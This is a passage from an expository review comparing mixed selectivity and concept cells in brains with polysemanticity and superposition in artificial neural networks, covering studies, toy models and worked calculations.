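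Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2019), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for codes of this kind in monkeys. The animals learned which action to take for each of four pictures and which pictures led to reward. From time to time, these rules changed for all the pictures at once, without a signal. After finding that the rules had changed for one picture, a monkey could infer the new rules for the others, so it was useful to represent the context, meaning the current set of rules, separately from the pictures.

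The researchers called a variable abstract if a decoder trained to read it from some of the eight combinations of picture and context still worked on the rest. To measure shattering dimensionality, they tested linear classifiers on all 35 ways of dividing the eight combinations into two groups of four. Prefrontal cortex and hippocampus represented several variables abstractly, and linear classifiers could also separate many of the other divisions, as in the half-strength example. A population can therefore generalise well and still have a high dimensionality, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

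Linear mixed cells are the natural candidates for the part of such a code that generalises. Vaccari and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had found them only marginally in real recordings. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025) linked linear mixed cells in monkeys to populations that generalised over both what the animal was looking at and the social state. Regression tests easily miss weak interactions, so differences in statistical power may partly explain the disagreement over how common these cells are.

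The balance can also shift with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) followed macaques as they learned from scratch an exclusive-or rule based on colour and shape. Early on, the prefrontal code was high-dimensional, with colour, shape and their interaction mixed at random. Later it became low-dimensional and selective for the rule. When the monkeys applied the rule to new stimuli, the code became abstract, so that the same activity pattern represented a given answer regardless of the stimulus.

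Nonlinear mixing is necessary for high dimensionality but doesn't guarantee it. In that experiment, a late-stage neuron that signals the exclusive-or of colour and shape is as nonlinear as a cell can be with respect to those two variables. But it is pure with respect to the rule, and a population of identical cells would have one dimension. Something similar happens within a single trial. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports that in monkeys comparing two numbers, a detailed code for the numbers and their order gave way to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that held for new pairs.

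### Whether cells fall into categories

Cells that mix variables might do so in a few standard combinations or in every possible proportion. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes categorical populations, in which cells form clusters with similar response profiles, from category-free populations, in which the profiles vary continuously.

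Whether neurons fall into categories is partly independent of the code's dimensionality. A population with three types of cell, responding to a, b and ab, is categorical and has all three dimensions that four conditions allow. A population of random linear mixtures of a and b has no categories and only two dimensions. But if all cells of a type respond identically, k types can span at most k dimensions.

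In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland found a population of neurons that did not fall into distinct categories. Rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came at a high or low rate. The firing of neurons in posterior parietal cortex varied with the animal's choice and the type of stimulus, and cells combined the two in seemingly random proportions. Each cell's response profile was no more similar to those of its nearest neighbours than random mixing would produce.

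Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for rat orbitofrontal cortex in 2019. Their rats made perceptual judgements about odours for rewards of different sizes. A clustering method that used no decision model sorted the neurons into distinct groups, and each group's response profile matched a quantity from a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that projected to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, carried only one of these quantities, the integrated value of the options. This anatomical result is the strongest evidence for distinct groups because it links a type of response to the neurons' connections.

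The two studies used different brain areas and tasks, so both could be right. They also differ in what counts as a natural variable. Confidence depends jointly on the evidence and the choice, so a cell that encodes confidence looks like a nonlinear mixture to an experimenter who records only those two. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) treats this as a separate hypothesis, in which neurons encode useful intermediate quantities instead of arbitrary mixtures. But the choice of variables cannot explain the whole disagreement, because cells that cluster in one set of coordinates usually cluster in another too.

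Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, tried to settle the matter by comparing brain areas within one species and one task. They analysed public recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to bring a picture to the centre of a screen, and in some blocks of trials the picture appeared on one side 80 percent of the time. The researchers used a regression model to describe each neuron by eight numbers, which measured its sensitivity to variables such as the side of the picture, the choice, the reward and whisker movement.

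The researchers then looked for clusters within each region and scored how well separated they were. A clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of points into groups, so they repeated the procedure on artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The artificial data also produced some apparent clusters, and only three regions had clearly better clusters than their artificial counterparts: primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex, and the part of primary somatosensory cortex for the upper limb. Clustering weakened from sensory towards cognitive areas, with a rank correlation of −0.63. This agrees with the view of Tye and colleagues that pure selectivity occurs mainly where signals enter the sensory systems or leave the motor systems.

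Clusters reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, even after they excluded the regions that had clusters of their own. Regions therefore specialise to some extent, although the neurons within most regions do not divide into types.

The dimensionality results depend on the measure. Posani and colleagues used 16 combinations of four variables and calculated the participation ratio,

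PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. It rose along the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive areas, and was lower where clustering was stronger. Shattering dimensionality, by contrast, was above 90 percent of its maximum everywhere. The half-strength code shows how both can be true. Its participation ratio is about 2.45 out of a possible 3, because the third direction carries little variance, but a readout can still compute every function. The final version, which *Nature* published in July 2026, has the title "Rarely categorical and highly separable", and "highly separable" is the more accurate description of the finding.

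The direction of the trend may also depend on the task. In monkeys that sorted stimuli by motion or colour, dimensionality fell towards prefrontal cortex as a few categories replaced continuous sensory detail. Posani and colleagues reduced each variable to two values, which removes most of the detail we would expect sensory areas to represent.

The analysis could more easily miss real categories than find false ones. The regression explained on average only 16 percent of the variance in firing, and some of the regions tested had as few as 50 usable neurons, so a small specialised group could go undetected. All the evidence comes from one fairly simple task with a wheel and a screen, and two cells that respond differently to fear or thirst could have the same response profile in that task. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi said that neurons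 might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, he described specialised neurons as exceptions to the rule, and his group is now looking for the same pattern in human recordings.

Churchland suggested in The Transmitter that neurons do not fall into categories because a brain is easier to build if axons do not have to find precise targets. Imprecise targeting reduces the instructions needed to build the connections, but cells with a single meaning reduce the number of connections, so the two arguments favour different codes. The striatum-projecting cells in the rat suggest that some pathways have precise targets. Testing how common such pathways are would require matching each neuron's responses to its molecular type or its projections, but the mouse survey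 classified neurons by their activity alone.

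## Telling mixed selectivity, rotation and superposition apart

An artificial neuron that fires both for French text and for chemical formulas looks much like a cell in prefrontal cortex with mixed selectivity. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), "mixed selectivity" is the usual term in neuroscience for polysemanticity. But neurons described by the same term may respond to several things for different reasons. A response to two seemingly unrelated things could have at least five causes: superposition, a rotation of the features away from the neuron axes, nonlinear mixing, a shared property that the observer missed, and an accident of initialisation. More than one can affect the same neuron.

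### Rotation without overlap

Rotation is easy to confuse with superposition, although it involves no compression. Suppose feature 1 is "written in French" and feature 2 is "contains a chemical formula", each with the value 0 or 1. If each had its own neuron, the activations would simply be f₁ and f₂. Turning this code by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

so the feature directions are w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71).

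| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, so both would be called polysemantic. But the feature directions are at right angles, since w₁ · w₂ = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and each feature can be read back exactly even when both are present. In the triangle of three features in two neurons, when two features are active, each is read back as 0.5. Shi and colleagues use the 45-degree case to explain why they define superposition by the overlaps between feature directions. A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but doesn't change those overlaps.

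A ReLU makes rotation less likely, because the ReLU would set neuron 1 to zero when only feature 2 is present. Rotation is therefore more plausible in a transformer's residual stream than among its MLP neurons.

### Sharing under pressure of capacity

Superposition gives a network a reason to share neurons, namely that it has more useful features than neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe this as an allocation problem, in which each feature receives a fraction of a dimension:

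Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's, as is true of both features in the rotated code. Each of the three features in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of neurons, and in both codes they add up to 2.

As Shi and colleagues recount, the benefit of sharing dimensions in this model depends on the ratio E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If the ratio is below 3, its value for a normal distribution, the best allocation gives each feature a whole dimension or none. Above 3, moderately important features can share dimensions. For a feature that is usually 0, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, the ratio is 1/p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is present.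 Sharing can therefore help when the feature is present on less than a third of inputs. This threshold holds for independent features and this model's loss, so it may not apply to a language model.

A shortage of neurons can also cause polysemanticity without superposition. Bricken and colleagues analysed a single on-off neuron that did best by firing for two of four features, but no decoder could tell those two apart from its output. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition excludes features that cannot be recovered.

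### Nonlinear mixing

Suppose f₁ is 1 for French text, f₂ is 1 for text containing a chemical formula, and both are otherwise 0. A neuron with the response f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ gives 1 for either feature alone and 0 for a French chemistry textbook, which has both. An experimenter who tests the features only separately cannot distinguish it from a neuron that adds them. This neuron responds to both features because it computes their exclusive-or, which a later neuron may need, and not because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

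Nonlinear mixing and superposition have nearly opposite purposes. Nonlinear mixing can spread two variables over three dimensions, which lets a linear readout pick out any combination of them. Superposition can represent three features in two dimensions, which saves a neuron but causes interference. They also suit different inputs. In the monkeys' memory task, every variable had a value on every trial, whereas superposition works well only when most features are absent most of the time.

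Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In numerical comparisons, this mixing reduced the accuracy of stimulus estimates more than either halving every neuron's gain or doubling the variance of the spike counts relative to their mean. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli instead of the stimuli themselves. Their analysis covers linear and unbiased estimators, so it provides little evidence about networks that suppress interference with a threshold.

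A layer can contain both nonlinear mixing and superposition, because a combination of variables can itself be a feature. Ten binary variables have 1,013 products of two or more variables. A layer of 100 neurons that had to supply 200 of those products to later layers would mix variables nonlinearly and also hold more features than it has neurons. The distinction between the two therefore depends partly on what counts as a feature, and there is no agreed list of features for networks trained on open-ended data.

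### A shared property that the observer missed

Some neurons look polysemantic because the observer grouped the inputs by the wrong property, like the unit that responds to 1907, 1917 and 1927. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found a more common case in language models. A neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and sentences about rivers may just detect the word "bank".

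To separate word form from meaning, they compared MLP activity between paired sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. The sentences covered 407 words with several meanings. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than two synonyms did. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

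This affects how researchers count polysemantic neurons. Among inputs that contained ambiguous words, about 57 percent of the pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. That figure comes from sentences chosen for their ambiguous words, and Ait Hou and Hwa say it isn't a general rate. When they corrected a standard score for GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), only 6.5 percent of flagged neurons changed category in one layer, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considered only 50 word detectors per word.

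Their broader label, "sense-blind", is less convincing as evidence of word detection. It covers any active unit that responds about equally to both senses of a word. One example is an SAE latent that fired for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on 47.5 percent of all inputs. No single word form explains such a response, though they conclude that the latent encodes lexical form. Missed properties probably explain a limited share of polysemantic neurons, and the neuron that responds to citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text does not look like one of them.

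### Chance allocation at initialisation

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Their model, described in detail in an earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, resembles the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In both, n features enter a layer of m neurons, and the same weights, followed by a ReLU, reconstruct them. Lecomte et al.'s model differs in that m is at least as large as n, only one feature is present at a time, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer.

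Leaving out constant factors, training changes the direction of feature i by

(1 − |wᵢ|²) wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size until the vector has length 1. The last term shrinks every weight by the same amount, λ, per unit of time. If 1 − |wᵢ|² is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, a weight of 0.5 grows by 0.03 per unit of time and a weight of 0.1 shrinks by 0.01. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest.

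Two features can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m for any given pair. If the weights have the same sign, the middle term shrinks them, and at least one feature usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, wᵢ · wⱼ is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing pushes the features apart. The neuron then signals one feature with positive activations and the other with negative ones. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

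n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with 256 features and layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons followed this trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

The shared pair has an overlap of −1, the largest possible magnitude, even though the layer has more than enough neurons to separate the two. Finding overlapping directions therefore does not establish that the network was short of neurons.

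The main objection, which a reader raised in the comments, is that the features never occur together in training. If they did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might undo the sharing. Lecomte and his co-authors replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. If two independent features are each present on 1 percent of inputs, they coincide on only one input in 10,000, so the pressure to separate them would be weak, though the researchers did not test how weak.

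A more serious limitation is that the features sharing a neuron have opposite signs. The InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars responds positively to both, and a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative value. The report suggests that two features can share a neuron with the same sign when other neurons indicate the context, but its experiments do not cover that case. The penalty on activations is also unusual in modern training. The later paper adds that neural noise can have the same effect as this penalty.

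### Predictions that separate the causes

The five causes make different predictions, which follow from the examples above.

| Cause | Features and neurons | Dimensionality | Both inputs together | More sparsity | Wider layer, same features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More features than neurons | At most one dimension per neuron, so fewer than features | Contributions add, but readouts interfere | More sharing | Pressure to share ends when neurons match features |
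| Rotation | No more features than neurons | One dimension per feature | Contributions add and readouts are exact | No change | Mixing can remain |
| Nonlinear mixing | Possibly few variables and many neurons | More dimensions than variables | Response differs from the sum | No direct effect | Mixing remains if the task needs it |
| Missed property | One feature explains the neuron's inputs | One direction for that feature | Depends on the missed property | No change | Neuron can stay as it is |
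| Chance allocation | No more features than neurons | Opposed pairs share a dimension | Opposed features cancel | Sharing does less harm | Shared neurons decline as 1/m |

Presenting both inputs together is the most practical of these tests, because it requires only a suitable stimulus. It identifies nonlinear mixing, but it should use activations from before the ReLU, because the ReLU would make even simple sums look nonlinear. The test can't separate rotation from superposition at a single neuron, since contributions add in both. Separating them requires reading out each feature from the whole layer and looking for errors when other features are present.

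Widening the layer should distinguish superposition from chance allocation if the number of features stays fixed, but that is hard to ensure. With 256 features, a layer of 256 neurons no longer needs to share neurons between features, whereas chance would still produce about 64 shared neurons. A wider language model can also learn features that a narrower one had to drop, so polysemantic neurons may survive widening because the model still has more features than neurons.

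### Tests in trained networks

The clearest evidence for the effect of sparsity comes from toy networks whose features the experimenters built themselves, and evidence from ordinary trained networks is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee and others on the Pythia family of language models, in which early-layer neurons responded to a compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, adding up the activity of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other sequences in the data. A feature in superposition should behave this way, but each neuron could instead have detected a finer property of the compound, with the sum detecting when those properties occurred together. Gurnee and his co-authors also did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

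Two further experiments in the survey changed the number of neurons. In synthetic classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues made the hidden layer as wide as the number of classes. The feature directions became orthogonal, and small input changes designed to cause errors failed in all 1,000 attempts. This fits the capacity account well, but only for networks with a known number of features. Kong and colleagues split neurons into several units with fewer inputs each, keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, their measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all where neurons had carried the most features. Random splits worked almost as well. The experiment supports the idea that shared neurons can hurt performance, but both scarce capacity and unlucky allocation predict an improvement when features have more neurons.

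Researchers have also compared language models of different widths. One toy analysis of superposition predicts that the error from interference is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, and measurements on open models are consistent with this. However, the analysis treats each vocabulary token as a feature and examines only the last step, which turns activations into predictions. It does not cover the intermediate layers, where most of the disputed neurons are.

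Nobody has yet measured how many of a real network's polysemantic neurons each of these causes explains. *Incidental polysemanticity* raised the question of whether most polysemanticity is necessary or incidental, and in September 2026 Shi and colleagues wrote that the relative contributions of rotation, redundancy from noise in training, and superposition were still unmeasured in a trained model. The toy results make superposition a good default hypothesis for networks that handle very many sparse features, but they do not justify treating any particular polysemantic neuron as a sign of it.

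### The evidence for superposition in brains

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, made the most direct attempt to find superposition in brain recordings. They reasoned that if features share neurons, some directions in activity space should have a clearer meaning than any single neuron. They used K-means to sort images into groups with similar patterns of activity, and took the centre of each group as a candidate direction.

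They then measured the similarity of the five images that most strongly activated each neuron or direction, using LPIPS, a measure based on the internal responses of an image-recognition network. Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgements of which images should excite a given neuron. Agreement reached 0.71 in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier.

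The K-means directions were more interpretable than the layer's neurons. They also scored higher on average than the best sparse autoencoder (−0.0159 against −0.0188, in arbitrary units where higher is better). In a second test, a program predicted which of two images would activate a neuron or direction more. Directions were easier to predict than neurons. The gain was largest when similarity meant matching colour and smaller when it meant belonging to the same category.

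Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to three sets of brain data:

- recordings from 449 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex, with 447 face images and 932 images of other objects
- recordings from 159 neurons in a macaque face area, with 2,100 images of human and monkey faces
- functional MRI from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 natural images

In the first set, Klindt and colleagues describe the gain over single sites as at least as large as in ResNet50, with clear groups for faces, round objects and keyboard keys. The gain was also significant in the face area. Higgins and colleagues had matched those neurons one to one with the units of disentangled models, but the K-means directions matched such models even better. In the MRI data, directions were more interpretable than voxels in every brain area tested in one person, and they also corresponded better between people.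 Klindt and colleagues concluded that the brain "might" use superposition, which is more cautious than some later summaries of their work.

The findings are good evidence that a combination of neurons can be easier to interpret than a single neuron. They are weak evidence for superposition, because a rotated code with no overlaps would also contain directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons. In ResNet50, the results for a layer of 256 neurons were about the same with 128, 256 and 512 directions. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting 512 groups does not show that the layer has 512 features.

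The gap also appeared in untrained networks, which had learned no features and so had nothing to store in superposition. Part of the advantage must therefore come from the images and the method. K-means groups images that produce similar activity across the whole layer, whereas the images that most excite one neuron need only have that neuron's high activation in common. It is not surprising that the k-means groups look more coherent. It is also easy for a group to count as coherent on this measure, since Tolga Bolukbasi and others, whom Shi and colleagues cite, found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

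Brain recordings are noisy, and noise can produce the same result even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images contain a face, and a pure face neuron's response averages 1 for faces and 0 for everything else, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. About three faces and one other image will produce a response above 1.5, so the neuron's top five images will usually include one or two without a face. Averaging 25 such neurons with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the top five will almost certainly all be faces. Averaging would also make a direction match a disentangled model better than any of its individual neurons does. Showing each image repeatedly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

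Small samples can even create overlaps that the brain doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 neurons represent 1,000 features in directions at right angles, rotated at random, so there is no superposition. An experimenter who records 100 of the neurons sees only 100 of each direction's 1,000 coordinates. At most 100 directions can be at right angles in that space, so most pairs will now overlap, with a typical cosine of around 0.1, and the recording will seem to hold ten features per neuron. The relevant comparison is between the number of features an area represents and the number of neurons in the whole area, and we can't get either number from 449 sites. MRI voxels are even less suited to this comparison, because each one already combines many neurons.

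Klindt's later synthesis, *From superposition to sparse codes*, uses additivity to address the question. If a network represents features as directions, its activity for an image of an elephant and a pink ball should be close to the sum of its activities for each one alone. In ten such comparisons with a vision transformer, the similarity between the combined activity and the sum was significantly higher than a baseline. The same test on the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network rather than the images.

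This result is evidence against purely nonlinear mixing in that network. It is not evidence for overlapping directions over orthogonal ones, since a code with a separate neuron for each feature would also pass the test. The test measures only the angle between two activity vectors, so it cannot distinguish a summed response from an averaged one. When two motions are shown at once, cells in the visual area MT respond with close to the average of their responses to each, so a similar result in brain data would be hard to interpret.

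The synthesis treats it as very likely that the world has more features than a network or brain area has neurons. This is reasonable, but superposition depends on how many of those features the system represents, and a brain area might represent only a small selection. The framework also relies on a theorem that trained classifiers recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation. Shi and colleagues note that this theorem assumes as many dimensions as features. It therefore does not cover the case in which features outnumber neurons.

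A more interpretable description also isn't necessarily closer to the brain. The synthesis describes a 2012 study in which Brian Murphy and others replaced dense word vectors with sparse, non-negative ones. Precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46 to 92 percent, but the sparse vectors predicted functional MRI responses about as well as the dense ones.

A better test would look for interference between features. If two rare features have overlapping directions in a brain area, showing the animal both at once should distort the readout of each by an amount predictable from the overlap, and the animal should make the corresponding mistakes. If the code is only rotated, these errors should not occur. Experimenters would need to estimate the directions from a large share of the area's neurons, because otherwise the overlaps could come from the sampling.

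## Concept cells and highly selective units in networks

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that each seem to respond to one person, place or thing, in whatever form it appears, and to almost nothing else. This region lies deep in the brain, includes the hippocampus and amygdala, and is important for memory. Concept cells look much less mixed than the cells in prefrontal cortex. They are the closest thing in biology to a neuron with one meaning, so it matters how well the recordings support that description.

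### Photographs, drawings and names

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and buildings, some of them chosen after an interview. The researchers identified the pictures that had driven at least one unit, meaning a single cell or a few cells whose spikes they could not separate. In a second session, they showed three to eight views of each of those subjects. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count over six presentations was at least two and more than five standard deviations above baseline.

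Of 993 units in the second sessions, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 units responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. To test whether a unit responded to a person or just to a particular photograph, the researchers measured how well its responses separated all the pictures of that person from the rest. In 51 units, the responses separated these pictures better than they separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets.

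One hippocampal unit fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to pictures of someone else in the costume. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This unit may have responded to what the patient believed the picture showed, though the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

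Later recordings also included spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

### Selectivity, invariance and uniqueness

The term "concept cell" can suggest three properties. A cell is selective if it responds to few concepts. It is invariant if it responds to a concept in many formats, such as photographs, drawings and names. It is unique if no other cell represents that concept. A cell that had all three properties and responded to only one concept would be a "grandmother cell". *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces this idea to the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin in the 1960s.

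Many selective cells are not invariant. Only 8 of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study responded to both a person and the person's written name, although the researchers tested names in most sessions. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and uses the term "concept cell" only for the 86 that also responded to the matching written name.

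Each concept almost certainly has more than one cell that responds to it. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons. If each concept had just one cell, a session with 94 pictures and 47 recorded units would have about a 1 in 230,000 chance of including both a concept and its cell. Researchers find responsive cells in nearly every session, so many cells must respond to each concept. The discoverers of concept cells never claimed that each concept had only one, and they titled their later review *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

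### How much a hundred pictures can rule out

A cell that responds to one person in a test of 100 pictures may still have many other meanings. If it has probability p of responding to any given concept, the chance that n other concepts reveal a second response is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a cell responds to 1 in 1,000 concepts, and a patient is shown one that drives it along with 99 others, the chance that the cell responds to any of the others is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹, or 9.4 percent. If the patient knows 20,000 concepts, the cell responds to about 20 of them, yet nine times out of ten it will appear to respond to only one.

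| Share of concepts that drive the cell | Number out of 20,000 | Chance that 99 others reveal a second response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 9.4% |
| 0.23% | 46 | 20% |
| 0.54% | 108 | 41% |
| 1% | 200 | 63% |

For a 95 percent chance of revealing a second response in the cell in the first row, researchers would need to show it about 3,000 other concepts. Showing each picture six times, for one second each time, would take five hours without a pause, whereas the sessions lasted about 30 minutes. The second sessions were even less likely to reveal a second response, because their roughly 89 pictures were mostly repeated views of about 14 subjects. If those were the only subjects, the chance would fall to 1.3 percent.

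The tests also exaggerate selectivity by showing the preferred person unusually often. Suppose a cell fires for every appearance of Aniston and for 1 in 1,000 other things. If a test shows seven pictures of her and 80 of other things, about 99 percent of the cell's responses will be to her. If she accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the things the patient sees in ordinary life, only about 9 percent will be.

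In the 2005 recordings, eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals or objects. However, six of those eight may have combined signals from several cells, so two neighbouring cells with one meaning each could explain them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave a better argument against a single meaning. They noted that a picture that triggers a cell can be found within half an hour, which suggests that each cell has more than one meaning.

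### Estimating how many concepts drive a cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that argument into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of concepts that drive a neuron, and treat every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data. If the neuron then responds to r of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives a the probability density

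f(a) = (S + 1) C(S, r) aʳ (1 − a)^(S − r)

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures from S. For one response to 100 pictures, the density peaks at 1 percent, whether the cell really has one meaning or 200. A single cell therefore says little, so the researchers extended the calculation to whole sessions, using how many units responded and how many pictures drove at least one unit. In his thesis, Waydo (2008), in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, explains that computing sparseness directly from firing rates breaks down in such a sparse system, because the result is extremely sensitive to noise.

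The data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. Averaged over sessions, the probability density for *a*, the fraction of neurons that respond to a given concept, peaked at 0.23 percent and had a mean of 0.54 percent. Among a billion neurons, a typical concept would then activate between two and five million. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, then at 0.54 percent each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

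Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper limit, partly because they chose pictures familiar to the patients and partly because cells that never fired during a recording were left out of the calculation. The figure also depends on how they defined a response, and lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three raised the mean to 1.2 percent.

The model fits less well than they suggest. In a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, it predicts that 15.9 units will respond to at least one picture, but the recordings averaged 7.9. The number of pictures that drove at least one unit was 16.4, close to the predicted 17.9. Cells may differ widely in selectivity, contrary to the model's assumption, or several pictures may have driven the same unit because they showed the same person. In either case, the average may not describe a typical cell.

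The number of concepts per cell also depends on what the area represents. If each cell responded to one concept out of 20,000, a typical session would produce only about 0.2 responsive units. But Waydo and colleagues consider whether these neurons signal how recent or familiar something is, with the system tracking only hundreds of items at a time. With 500 items, including all the pictures shown, cells that each responded to one concept would produce about seven responsive units, close to the number found.

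On the larger estimate, concept cells are polysemantic if their many concepts are unrelated, but superposition is not necessary, because a billion neurons for 20,000 concepts is 50,000 neurons per concept. *When shared concept cells support associations* assumes that each concept activates a random 0.23 percent of cells and calculates how many cells two concepts share. With a billion neurons, two unrelated concepts would share about 5,300 of the 2.3 million cells that each activates, so they would hardly interfere. The estimate covers only objects, however, and neurons could be in shorter supply if the area also stores very large numbers of individual events.

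### Evidence for broader tuning

Other recordings suggest that the typical cell in this region is less selective than the famous examples. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, found that 28 percent of neurons in the hippocampus encoded several objects, while 18 percent encoded only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30 and 19 percent. The objects came from several categories.

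In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. Only 785 of 4,917 units met the usual criterion for a response. About half of the responsive hippocampal units responded to just one picture, as the concept-cell account would suggest, but units that responded to several often preferred pictures from the same category. A classifier trained on the population's responses to half the pictures in each category could identify the category of the others.

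Even across only the units that failed the response criterion, two pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than two from different categories. Studying only the responsive cells therefore discards some of the information the population carries. Reber and colleagues propose that the cells have "semantic tuning curves", meaning that a cell's response declines gradually as things become less similar in meaning to the one that evokes its strongest response.

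*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) gives a more specific version of this idea. Cao, Zhang and colleagues recorded from patients who viewed 500 pictures from 50 categories, and used activity in the ventral temporal cortex, an earlier visual area, to construct a space in which similar objects lie close together. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to objects within particular regions of that space. This would explain why the different things a neuron responds to are often related. *A theory of the brain* mentions one cell that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. A region of the space could cover both items in each pair, in which case each cell would be responding to a shared property that the observer missed. But a space built from responses to pictures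 does not by itself explain why a cell responds to a written name.

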